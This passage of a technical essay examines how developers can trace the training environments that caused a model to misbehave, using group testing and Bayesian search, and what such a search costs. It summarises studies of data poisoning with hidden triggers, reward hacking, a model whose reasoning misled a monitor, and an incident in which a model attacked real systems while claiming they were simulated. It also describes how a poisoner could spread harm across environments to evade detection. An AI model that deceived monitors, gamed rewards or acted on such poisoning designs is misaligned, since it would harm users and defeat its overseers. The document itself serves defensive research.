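| 3 | B to H | positive | A can go, and B is necessary |
| 4 | B | negative | B has a partner |
| 5 | B, F, G, H | positive | C, D and E can go |
| 6 | B, H | negative | F or G is necessary |
| 7 | B, G, H | positive | F can go, and G is necessary |
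| 8 | B, G | positive | B and G are sufficient |

Finding each member of a combination among N environments takes about log2 N runs, plus a check. For a pair among 4,096 environments, that is about 26 runs. No method can guarantee success in fewer than 23, because there are 8,386,560 possible pairs. Finding a single joint cause therefore takes hardly more runs than finding two separate culprits, if the developer recognises it and switches to the right search.

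Finding several joint causes is harder. For pairs, Angluin and Chen's *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* gives a method that finds all m of them in a number of runs proportional to m log N. According to *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries*, a randomised version takes four rounds if m is known and five if it is not. Choosing every run in advance takes many more runs. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) cites a lower bound proportional to m² log N or N², whichever is smaller. For ten pairs among 4,096, that is about ten times as many runs as the adaptive method needs, ignoring constants. The paper avoids this bound by assuming that the joint causes are random, but a poisoner would choose them.

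The worst cases mix causes of different sizes. Suppose six environments form one joint cause, and some of them also belong to harmful pairs. A run that includes all six may be positive because of a pair, so the result doesn't establish whether the six form a joint cause. Angluin and Chen proved that the number of runs can grow as fast as (2m/r)^(r/2), where m is the number of causes and r is the size of the largest. With 30 causes and r = 6, this is 1,000 runs, again ignoring constants.

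However, the developer does not need to find every cause. They can find one, repair all its members, and test what remains, repeating this until the remaining pool tests negative. Each repair may disable several other causes at once.

### Thresholds and suppressors again

Damaschke introduced group testing with a threshold, t, in 2006. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) describes two ways to turn it into ordinary group testing.

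One approach is to put t − 1 known culprits into every test, so that a single further culprit makes it positive. The developer can find the first culprits with the hypergraph search, because any t weak culprits together act as a joint cause. With six weak culprits among 4,096 environments and a threshold of t = 3, finding the first three takes about 39 runs, including checks. The developer then keeps two of them in every run and repeatedly halves the remaining environments, which finds the other three culprits in at most another 39 runs. The total of about 78 is not far above the counting bound of 63.

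The other is to include every suspect t times. For environments, this means giving each suspect t times its usual share of training, which works only if the effect grows in proportion to the share.

van der Hofstad and colleagues found that, for one common random design, a threshold makes no difference to the number of tests when culprits are rare and reduces it when they are more common. If culprits are a fixed share of the pool, thresholds appear to make the problem harder, unless the tester can use one of the two conversions. A real behaviour score probably has no sharp threshold. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (2013) considers a more realistic rule, under which the chance of a positive test rises steadily between a lower and an upper limit.

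The number of tests needed depends on how many suppressors, or inhibitors, there are. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2014) gives a fixed design that needs on the order of d log N tests to find d culprits among N environments if there are no more than about d inhibitors. If the number of inhibitors, r, is much larger than d, the design needs on the order of (r²/d) log N tests.

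If the developer already knows one culprit, they can easily find a suppressor by reversing the test. They keep the culprit in every run, and a negative result means that the suppressor is among the other environments in the mix. Zeller did this with a compiler that crashed on a certain program but worked when all 31 of its optimisation options were on. Seven tests found one option that prevented the crash, seven more found another, and the remaining 29 options did not prevent it.

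A culprit is harder to find when a suppressor hides it and nobody knows it exists. After the final check comes out negative, the developer can train on a few random halves of the remaining pool. If a half tests positive even though the whole pool tested negative, that half must contain a hidden culprit without its suppressor.

### Finding interactions with random subsets

The random designs described earlier can detect some joint causes. Adding B to a random subset has an effect only if all its partners are present. If each run keeps half the suspects, B's average effect is half its full effect when it has one partner, a quarter when it has two, and 0.2% when it has nine. If each run keeps 90%, the average effect with nine partners rises to 39%. Runs that keep most of the pool are therefore better at revealing joint causes, while runs that keep little of it are better at revealing redundant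 culprits. Varying the share between runs, as Lin and colleagues did, helps the developer find both.

An ordinary regression might then give B and G positive coefficients without showing that they act together. The developer could test combinations from the short list, since 20 environments form only 190 pairs. In principle, the developer could also add a regression column for each of the 8.4 million pairs among 4,096 environments. By the earlier rough calculation, finding three harmful pairs would then take about 96 noiseless runs, compared with 50 for three separate culprits. The estimate of 96 is optimistic, because pairs that share an environment are hard to tell apart. Triples would require over 11 billion columns.

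*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds which combinations of words in a prompt determine a language model's output, without listing every combination. It hides chosen sets of words and records how the output changes. It treats the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination, and assumes that only a few terms are large and that these involve few words. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so that the pattern of changes identifies the important combinations. The method handles about 1,000 inputs, and all its tests can run in parallel. But with the settings that Kang and colleagues used, 4,096 inputs would require about 46,000 tests, which is feasible if each test is one query to a model but impractical if each is a training run.

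Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, got equally accurate results with about a tenth as many tests. They noticed that important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that also matter, and fitted decision trees, which are good at finding such patterns. Their main comparison used at least 2N log2 N tests for a pool of N, or 768 for a pool of 64. A developer with a very large budget might manage that for 64 pipelines, but not for thousands of environments. The method also does worse when a combination matters but its parts do not.

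### Evidence that training data interact

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to training data, using image classifiers trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They found redundant groups of near-identical images, and groups of images from different classes that together influenced a prediction in a way that no single image did.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clean data can make poisoned data work. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user named Michael, so its answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these 5,000 examples, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 number sequences that the normal model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never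 otherwise. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, adding clean data raised the rate of German answers to prompts mentioning Michael from 0% to 98.7%.

Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced at most 4.0% German. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

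Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with reward hacking. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a grading criterion under a system prompt that asked it to. Under that prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were instead the model's own honest answers under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed at about 4%.

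Their explanation is that, in the poisoned data, the trigger (the name or the special prompt) always appears together with the task, so the model has no reason to connect the behaviour with the trigger in particular. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger supply the contrast. A simple regression model gives the strength of the learned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

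where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and a and c are constants. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones gives 0.76. The formula also fits the finding that unrelated data helped much less. Replacing all the clean number sequences with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero.

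If environments behave this way, vetting each one separately could miss a poisoned environment that becomes harmful only in the full mix. A leave-out test could also flag harmless environments, since removing the clean tasks removes the behaviour. Replacing suspect environments with trusted ones of the same type would reduce both problems by keeping the contrast in every run. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, with poison that the researchers constructed, and it is unclear whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

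There is some evidence from reinforcement learning itself, though it concerns skills. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, on a number game called CountDown, and on both. These were the average scores on two coding benchmarks:

| Training data | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
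| None | 67.5 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics problems | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| CountDown | 29.6 | 70.5 |
| Both | 64.2 | 67.4 |

Training on CountDown alone severely damaged the base model's coding, but adding the mathematics problems prevented almost all of the damage. If the two effects had added up, the score after training on both would have been about 23, which is 41 points below the actual score. For the instruction-tuned model, the sum of the effects predicts 63.5, only four points too low. Li and colleagues report one score per mixture, so the four-point difference could be noise, but the 41-point difference is far larger than the usual variation between seeds.

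Other work suggests that interactions are often modest. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of seven sources and found that including all 21 pairwise interactions improved predictions for two of three conditions. Using those interactions to choose a mixture raised the gain from 5.0 to 5.4 points on one model but lowered it from 5.8 to 4.9 on another. *DataFlex-RL* found no clear gain from adaptive mixtures, which also suggests that interactions are modest.

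Interactions therefore occur, but there is no good estimate of how often they determine whether a model misbehaves. It seems reasonable to begin with a search that assumes each culprit acts on its own, and to watch for groups that test positive when both of their halves test negative.

### A poisoner who expects the search

A poisoner who expects a search by retraining has good reason to spread the harm over many environments, because finding more culprits takes more runs, and each run must be repeated more often if the culprits are weak. In the earlier example with well-measured controls, three runs were enough to detect an effect of 7 points. If ten environments contribute 0.7 points each, detecting any one of them takes about 280 runs.

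Spreading the harm also has drawbacks for the poisoner, who must control more environments and risks discovery in each one. If a review catches a poisoned environment 10% of the time, it will catch at least one of ten about 65% of the time, and that one may lead the reviewers to the rest. An attack that needs several environments together can also fail if the developer repairs or drops one of them for some other reason. The total amount of poison must still be large enough. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour only when there were about 500 or more poisoned examples.

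Some findings suggest that a small amount of poisoned data is enough. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure.

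The developer's best defense is probably to group the suspect environments by source. If all ten weak environments came from one supplier and their effects add up, replacing everything from that supplier lowers the score by the full 7 points, which is large enough to detect with three runs. To avoid being caught this way, the poisoner would have to work through several suppliers that the developer has no reason to connect.

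## Using earlier suspicion to choose the first tests

The searches so far have started by treating every environment as equally likely to be poisoned, but a developer with a misbehaving model usually has some idea where to look. The logs of the original run contain clues, and reading them takes far less compute than retraining. The developer can use these clues to estimate an initial probability that each environment is poisoned, then choose the first tests based on those estimates.

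### Evidence available before retraining

- Rollout transcripts show whether the model already behaved this way in an environment during training.
- Reward comparisons show whether the behaviour paid. If rollouts that contain it earned more than other rollouts on the same task, the updates were making it more likely.
- Automated monitors flag environments that look exploitable or whose transcripts contain cheating.
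- The date an environment joined the mix can clear it of starting the behaviour, if the onset came earlier.
- The supplier or pipeline matters if other environments from the same source have had similar flaws.

A loophole matters only if the model finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against AI judges that sometimes accepted junk answers, such as a lone "{". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of junk and how often the judge accepted it, and called the product of the two rates "exposure". In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first kind it exploited had the highest exposure. Ranking the kinds by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first one exploited in six of those runs, and ranking them by how often the model produced them did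 so in two.

A developer could estimate each environment's exposure by sampling from a checkpoint saved before the onset. If a grader accepts a cheat 90% of the time but the model tries it once in 10,000 attempts, the exposure is 0.009%. If a stricter grader accepts 30% of cheats but the model cheats in 2% of attempts, the exposure is 0.6%, about 67 times as high. But real exploits may start out too rare to measure. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the junk answers by fine-tuning, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained any. They also compared patterns under a single judge, which is easier than comparing thousands of environments.

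### From clues to probabilities

For each clue, the developer estimates how much more often it turns up with culprits than with harmless environments. Multiplying these ratios gives each environment a weight w_i, and its starting probability is

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N).

Suppose there is one culprit among 4,096 environments, and a monitor flags 80% of culprits and 10% of harmless environments. Each flagged environment gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each unflagged one gets 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. If the monitor flags 400 environments, there is about an 80% chance that the culprit is among them, or 0.2% for each. The other 3,696 share the remaining 20%, at about 0.005% each.

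Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent. If a monitor and a reviewer both flag an environment because of the same transcript, that is one clue, and counting it twice makes the developer overconfident. The developer will usually have to guess the ratios, because no published study appears to report how often monitors flag environments that retraining later confirms as poisoned.

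### Splitting by probability

The Bayesian search described earlier needs no change. Each run still contains suspects whose probabilities add up to about one half, but that may now mean six environments instead of 2,048. If tests are always right, the average number of runs is at least the entropy of the starting probabilities,

H = sum of p_i × log2(1/p_i),

and the best sequence of splits needs less than one run more. With equal probabilities, H is 12. With 400 flagged environments holding 80%, it is

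0.72 + 0.8 × log2 400 + 0.2 × log2 3,696 = 0.72 + 6.92 + 2.37 = 10.0,

where 0.72 is the uncertainty about whether the culprit is among the flagged environments. If only ten environments hold the 80%, H falls to 0.72 + 2.66 + 2.40 = 5.8.

| Starting probabilities | Runs if the culprit is flagged | Runs if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 400 flagged environments hold 80% | about 9 | about 14 | about 10 |
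| Ten flagged environments hold 80% | about 4 | about 14 | about 5.8 |

The 400 flags save so little because halving already takes few runs. Even if the poisoned environment were certain to be among those flagged, ruling out the other nine tenths of the pool would save just over three runs, whereas it would save thousands for a developer who tested environments one at a time.

A more thorough audit can be less useful to the search because it may flag more of the pool. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked AI models to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests of 49 software-repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. If an audit flagged 57.8% of a pool and the poisoned environment were certain to be among those flagged, the flags would save only 0.8 runs. To save more, the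 auditor would have to rank the flaws, for example by exposure.

With ten strong suspects, the first run could contain six of them, which together have a 48% chance of including the culprit. If that run is negative, the second contains the other four. If that is negative too, the developer halves the remaining 4,086 environments. With enough hardware, the developer could instead test all ten suspects separately at the same time, which has an 80% chance of finding the culprit in one round. At two days per run, this takes about seven days on average, including the cases where the developer has to search the rest of the pool, compared with about 12 days for splitting by probability and 24 for plain halving. Testing all ten at once uses slightly more runs on average than plain halving.

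Noise increases all these numbers but not the relative savings. If 10% of results are wrong, the theoretical minimum is about 23 runs with equal probabilities, 19 with the 400 flags and 11 with the ten.

With several culprits, the aim is still a group with an even chance of testing positive. In *Group Testing with Prior Statistics*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2014) studied items that are defective independently with different known probabilities, and showed that the minimum number of tests is close to the sum of the items' entropies, h(p_i). For an expected three culprits among 4,096 environments, this sum is 35.6 bits if all the probabilities are equal. It falls to 29.6 if 400 environments account for 80% of the expected culprits, and to 16.5 if ten do. The best first group shrinks from about 946 environments to 115 in the first case and to two or three in the second.

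### Evidence from software debugging

Programmers have tested weighted splitting when searching for the code change that introduced a bug. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) proposed scoring each change by how suspicious it looks and halving the total remaining score instead of the number of changes.

*BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) used only the age of each change. Half of the bugs in its 8,172 reports from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, came from the most recent 0.69% of changes. In simulated searches on later bugs, weighting by age reduced the average number of tests from 17.1 to 12.7 and helped in about 91% of cases.

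Dates are probably a weaker clue for environments. A developer has no record of thousands of past culprits, and in the earlier experiments with biased judges, the model took up to 478 steps to exploit a flaw that had been present from the start. A recently added environment deserves somewhat more suspicion than older ones, but not half the probability.

### When the flags are wrong

In the example with ten flagged environments, the search takes about eight fewer runs than plain halving if the culprit is among them and two more if it is not. It saves runs on average as long as the ten contain the culprit at least 20% of the time, even though the developer assumed 80% when planning the search. With 400 flagged environments, the break-even point rises to about 42% because the savings are smaller.

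Gao and colleagues describe a case where the clue was misleading. A compiler bug reported in 2020 came from a change made in 2013, but the first six tests all checked recent changes, and the search took 21 tests instead of 17. The difference was small partly because the method switches to ordinary halving after a few weighted steps.

Overconfidence does more harm. If the developer gives the ten flagged environments 99% of the probability instead of 80%, the search is about 0.3 runs shorter when they contain the culprit but more than four runs longer when they don't. At 100%, the developer can never identify an unflagged culprit, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A simple safeguard is to spread part of the probability, s, evenly over the whole pool. This limits the number of extra runs to about log2(1/s), which is one if s is 50% and 2.3 if it is 20%.

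The developer can sometimes safely drop the least likely suspects. Li and colleagues declare an item harmless without testing it if its probability of being harmful is below the permitted error rate divided by twice the number of items. For a 5% error rate and 4,096 environments, the cutoff is 0.0006%. Each unflagged environment in the examples has about a 0.005% probability of being poisoned, so the developer can't drop any of them.

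An environment should keep some probability of being a culprit even after reviewers dismiss its flag. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. If reviewers dismiss 90% of the flags on harmless environments and 30% of those on culprits, a dismissal cuts a flagged environment's weight from 8 to 2.7, which is still 12 times the weight of an environment that no monitor flagged.

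### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI published an investigation into why its models mentioned goblins so often. It found a cause, and does not describe using retraining to search for it. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. When GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. As described earlier, two thirds of the mentions of "goblin" came from the rarely used "Nerdy" personality.

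Because the habit had grown from one release to the next, the company suspected the training that taught models to adopt personalities. Its coding agent, Codex, helped compare outputs, and the comparison singled out the Nerdy reward. That reward favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would do so in roughly half.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was on, but the habit spread further. As goblins became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred, and that reusing model outputs as fine-tuning data had probably reinforced it. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

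Inspection worked well here for reasons that will not always apply. The behaviour was a word that a program could count, it was concentrated under one prompt, and the reward directly favoured it. In addition, the suspects were reward signals, each shared by many datasets, so there were presumably far fewer of them to check than if the suspects had been environments.

Retraining without this reward would have shown how much of the habit it caused. Mentions with and without the prompt could have risen together because of something else, such as another reward that favoured whimsical metaphors. OpenAI later retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a drop in goblin mentions could have come from any of the three changes. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its goblin mentions rose again even though it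 never launched with the Nerdy personality.

To separate the two suspected training causes, a developer could train four branches from a checkpoint before the increase, pairing either the original reward or a neutral replacement with either filtered or unfiltered fine-tuning data. With such strong suspicion, the developer could skip the search and use the runs to repeat these four branches. Evaluation noise would be small, because counting words takes so little compute that the sample could be very large.

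### Biased reasoning in Mythos 5

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search of training transcripts for the origin of biased reasoning in Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. The investigation found no single root cause. An AI classifier flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. During reinforcement learning, the share of flagged episodes fell from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5 and from 4.1% to 2.1% for Mythos Preview. It stayed between 2.4% and 2.9% for Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

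Anthropic takes the absence of a rise in biased reasoning as a sign that its environments do not directly reward it. This is good evidence against a widespread incentive, but weak evidence against one limited to a few environments. If environments that supply 0.1% of the episodes had taught the model to reason this way in all of those episodes, the overall rate would have risen by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would be easy to miss in a fall from 3.4% to 2.0%.

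The flagged episodes were also mostly unlike the incident. In Mythos 5's training, 42.1% of them involved the model deciding that the tests would not check something, and only 0.5% involved the excuse that a situation wasn't real. The rate of flagged episodes did not predict behaviour in later tests either. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same rate late in training, but Opus 4.6 showed much more biased reasoning in Anthropic's simulated scenarios.

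A narrower scan found a more promising cluster. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating software through its screen interface. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts and made up data. It was right that these systems were simulated, and the behaviour became less common as training went on.

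That cluster would be a sensible choice for the first leave-out test. The developer would replace the faulty tasks with sound ones of the same kind, train from an early checkpoint and measure biased reasoning in the simulated scenarios. But the evidence against these tasks is much weaker than that against the Nerdy reward, so the developer should still assign most of the probability to the rest of the pool and to causes outside it. Anthropic's fork experiment did not test these tasks, because it added alignment environments instead of removing suspected environments.

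Some harmful environments may leave no visible clue. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50% when the company removed the model's reasoning from the transcript.

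Deleting the visibly bad examples may not help either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini picks up in supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived scenario and confusion about the date. They found small sets of prompts where deleting the examples left both traits in place, but having a different model write the answers removed both traits. If environments behave the same way, the result of a leave-out test could depend on whether the developer deletes or replaces the suspect environments.

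## The compute bill for a complete search

A search of 40 tests may sound small, but each test run is a stretch of reinforcement learning on the model that misbehaved. The total compute is roughly

(m × r + c) × (b × F + E),

where m is the number of subsets, r the number of repeats of each, c the number of control and confirmation runs, b the length of a branch as a share of the full reinforcement-learning run, F the compute for that full run, and E the compute for one evaluation. With 40 subsets, five repeats and branches of 5%, the search itself takes 200 branches, or as much compute as ten full runs.

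Evaluation usually adds little compute. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) reports 132 runs of 100 steps each, with an evaluation every five steps. These evaluations took 1,515 of the 12,124 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Each evaluation used about two thirds as much compute as a training step, so a single evaluation after several hundred steps would add well under 1%. Failed runs can add more. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), failed attempts added 775 GPU-hours to a reinforcement-learning stage that otherwise took 1,697.

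### Why rollouts take most of the compute

A model writes a rollout one token (word fragment) at a time, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory again for every token, while the policy update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step's time. In the paper's own tests, which had shorter responses, the share was 49%, rising to 58% with longer reasoning.

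Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that generating rollouts took 87% of the energy for the final post-training stages of Olmo 3's open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The chips that updated the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. Low utilisation also raises the price of each calculation. When Epoch AI converts training compute into dollars, it assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining.

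Each branch has to generate its own rollouts. The original run's rollouts came from a model that was still training on the suspect environments, so reusing them would carry those environments' indirect effects into a run meant to exclude them.

Long agent tasks make the search slower and more expensive. In a synchronous system, the policy update can't start until the slowest rollout in the batch finishes. Chips that finish earlier sit idle, but the developer still pays for them. *Heddle* (2026) measured coding agents whose slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median one. *RollArt* (2025) found that resetting an environment and executing the model's actions can also cause long delays. Extra chips let more rollouts run in parallel but do little to speed up the slowest one. Asynchronous training reduces the idle time, but a branch should then use the same limit on the age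 of rollouts as the original run.

### The price of one branch

Public figures for a full run range from a few hundred GPU-hours to more than 100,000, and the largest jobs probably take far more. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) says that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost $5.6 million, which implies a rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The table uses that rate to convert GPU-hours to dollars, though newer chips usually rent for more.

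| Full run | GPU-hours | One 5% branch, GPU-hours | 200 branches at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with 8 billion parameters | 288 | 14 | $6,000 |
| Coding agent with 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 205 | $82,000 |
| Longest mathematics run with 8 billion parameters | 100,000 | 5,000 | $2.0 million |
| Last 21 days of Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion parameters | 113,000 | 5,600 | $2.3 million |
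| 4,864 chips for an assumed 30 days | 3.5 million | 175,000 | $70 million |

The first row comes from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the second from *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the third from Khatri and colleagues and the fourth from *Olmo 3*. The last row uses the size of the largest reinforcement-learning job in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which used 4,096 of its chips to generate rollouts. The 30 days are assumed for illustration. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute per task, mentioned earlier, gives a similar order of magnitude. At that rate, a full run over 4,096 single-task environments would cost $9.8 million, and ten runs would cost $98 million.

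The worked example below assumes that a full run takes 100,000 GPU-hours. One branch is 5% of that, or 5,000 GPU-hours, and costs $10,000. It takes about two days on 100 chips, as in earlier examples, but larger models may take longer. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 steps, so a 5% branch would have 370. *SortedRL* (2026) puts one rollout step of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 15 to 20 minutes, so 370 steps would take four or five days.

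### One search from alarm to fix

Suppose three of the model's 4,096 environments caused it to tamper with tests. The developer has 2,000 chips, enough to run 20 branches at once, and has already scored saved checkpoints to choose a fork point before the tampering began.

1. Controls and calibration. The developer trains ten branches with all the suspects in and ten with all of them replaced, each on a different seed. These show whether the search can work at all, where to put the threshold and how often a single run misleads.
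2. Search. Repeated halving needs up to 39 subsets when the number of culprits is unknown, so the developer budgets for 40. Each subset gets five branches and a majority vote.
3. Confirmation. The developer tests the three named environments on fresh seeds, in 35 branches.
4. Repair. The developer fixes or replaces the three and repeats the run at full length.

| Stage | Branches | GPU-hours | Days |
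|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and calibration | 20 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Search | 200 | 1,000,000 | 80 |
| Confirmation | 35 | 175,000 | 4 |
| Full-length run on 1,000 chips | none | 100,000 | 4 |
| Total | 255 | 1,375,000 | 90 |

A complete search costs about $2.75 million and takes about three months. The search stage alone takes ten times as much compute as the final run, but experiments and failed runs during development can take about as much. Morrison and colleagues found that these took 91% to 93% of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning compute, or ten to thirteen hours for every hour of the final runs.

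Even five repeats may not be enough. If one result in ten is wrong, the chance that all 40 votes are right is about 71%. If one in five is wrong, it drops to 9%. Ten controls of each kind are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, since ten correct results in a row are still compatible with an error rate of about 26%. The developer should use disagreements among the five repeats to keep updating the error-rate estimate during the search.

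### What counts as confirmation

Let R be the set of environments that the search flagged. Confirmation requires two conditions to hold on seeds that the search did not use.

- Removing only R from the full mix ends the behaviour.
- Adding only R to the trusted set produces the behaviour.

The first part shows that the list is complete enough to fix the problem. The second shows that the named environments can cause it without the other suspects. Fresh seeds matter because the search identified these environments partly from noisy results, and positives that occurred by chance during the search don't carry over to new runs.

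A list with two culprits and one harmless environment would pass both tests, so the developer should also add each named environment to the trusted set on its own. In the example, ten branches remove all three environments, ten add all three, and five for each environment add it alone, for a total of 35. If a single environment tests negative, it may be harmless or part of a joint cause, and the developer can find out which by leaving it out of the group of three.

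If one result in ten is wrong, ten branches without a culprit should give about one positive, and ten with a strong culprit should give about nine, so the two outcomes are easy to tell apart. If the first ten give many more positives than expected, the search has usually missed a culprit. If the second ten give far fewer than expected, that suggests a false accusation or a partner still hidden in the pool.

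Short branches can't show that the behaviour would not return later in training, which is one reason to evaluate the full-length run repeatedly. The developer would need that run anyway to produce the repaired model.

### Other ways to spend the compute

The table below compares the search stage of the example with some alternatives, again assuming that one result in ten is wrong. The figures for the Bayesian and random designs are rough, and those for the random designs assume that the developer has a good estimate of the number of culprits.

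| Search | Branches | Full runs' worth | Chance of the right answer | Days, unlimited chips | Days, 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, five repeats | 200 | 10 | 71% | 80 | 80 |
| Bayesian, five subsets at a time | about 100 | 5 | 95% | 40 | 40 |
| Random subsets, then a short list | about 210 | 10.5 | 87% | 4 | 22 |
| Random subsets, one round | about 300 | 15 | 95% | 2 | 30 |
| Each suspect left out once | 4,096 | 205 | almost none | 2 | 410 |

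The Bayesian search uses the least compute because it repeats a test only where doubt remains. The theoretical minimum is about 63 branches. The allowance of 100 covers the approximations needed for three culprits and the efficiency lost by choosing five subsets at a time.

The single round of 300 random subsets puts each suspect in about 75 runs, which is usually enough to tell culprits from harmless environments by their shares of positive results. The two-round version stops after 160 subsets, when about ten suspects stand out, and then tests each of these suspects five times. It uses nearly the same compute as halving with five repeats, but is more reliable and needs only two rounds. It seems the best choice for a developer with plenty of chips.

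Leaving out each suspect environment once would take 4,096 runs and 20.5 million GPU-hours, or $41 million. Apart from errors, every run would test positive, because at least two poisoned environments would remain in each.

Hardware limits matter more for the largest models. If the developer has only the chips that trained the original model, a search that needs as much compute as ten full runs takes ten times as long as that model's reinforcement learning did. For the assumed 30-day job on 4,864 chips, that is 300 days.

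### Shorter branches, early stopping and reuse

Halving the length of every branch halves the total compute if the results stay equally reliable. But if the shorter branches raise the error rate from 10% to 20%, each run gives about half as much information, so the developer needs 1.9 times as many runs and saves almost no compute.

Forecasting the end of a branch from its first half might save compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to reinforcement-learning scores and found that they predicted results well in mathematics, up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but less consistently in coding and planning. Cheating on tests happens mostly in coding tasks and often starts abruptly, so a smooth curve fitted before the onset would probably miss it.

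Stopping early is a safer way to save compute. If the developer starts with three repeats of a subset and launches the other two only when the first three disagree, the 40 votes take about 142 branches instead of 200. The extra rounds extend the search from 80 days to about 102. The developer can also end a branch as soon as it is clearly positive, though negative branches have to run to the end. If half the branches are positive and the behaviour appears midway through them on average, this saves another quarter of the compute.

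Random subsets have an advantage when the developer is investigating several behaviours, because the same branches can be reused for each one. The 300 branches take the compute of 15 full runs whether the developer scores them for one behaviour or four. Bayesian searches must be run separately for each behaviour and take about five full runs each, so the two methods use about the same compute at three behaviours. However, a behaviour with a much earlier onset would require an earlier fork, which would lengthen every branch.

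### Smaller stand-in models

The largest potential saving comes from running the search on a smaller model. At 288 GPU-hours each, 200 full-length runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent would take 57,600 GPU-hours and cost about $115,000. Researchers already run experiments on this scale. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 324 runs, covering 18 settings with six amounts of data and three seeds each, that took about 32,000 GPU-hours. The smaller model must learn the behaviour from the same environments as the original model, and the evidence on whether it does is discouraging.

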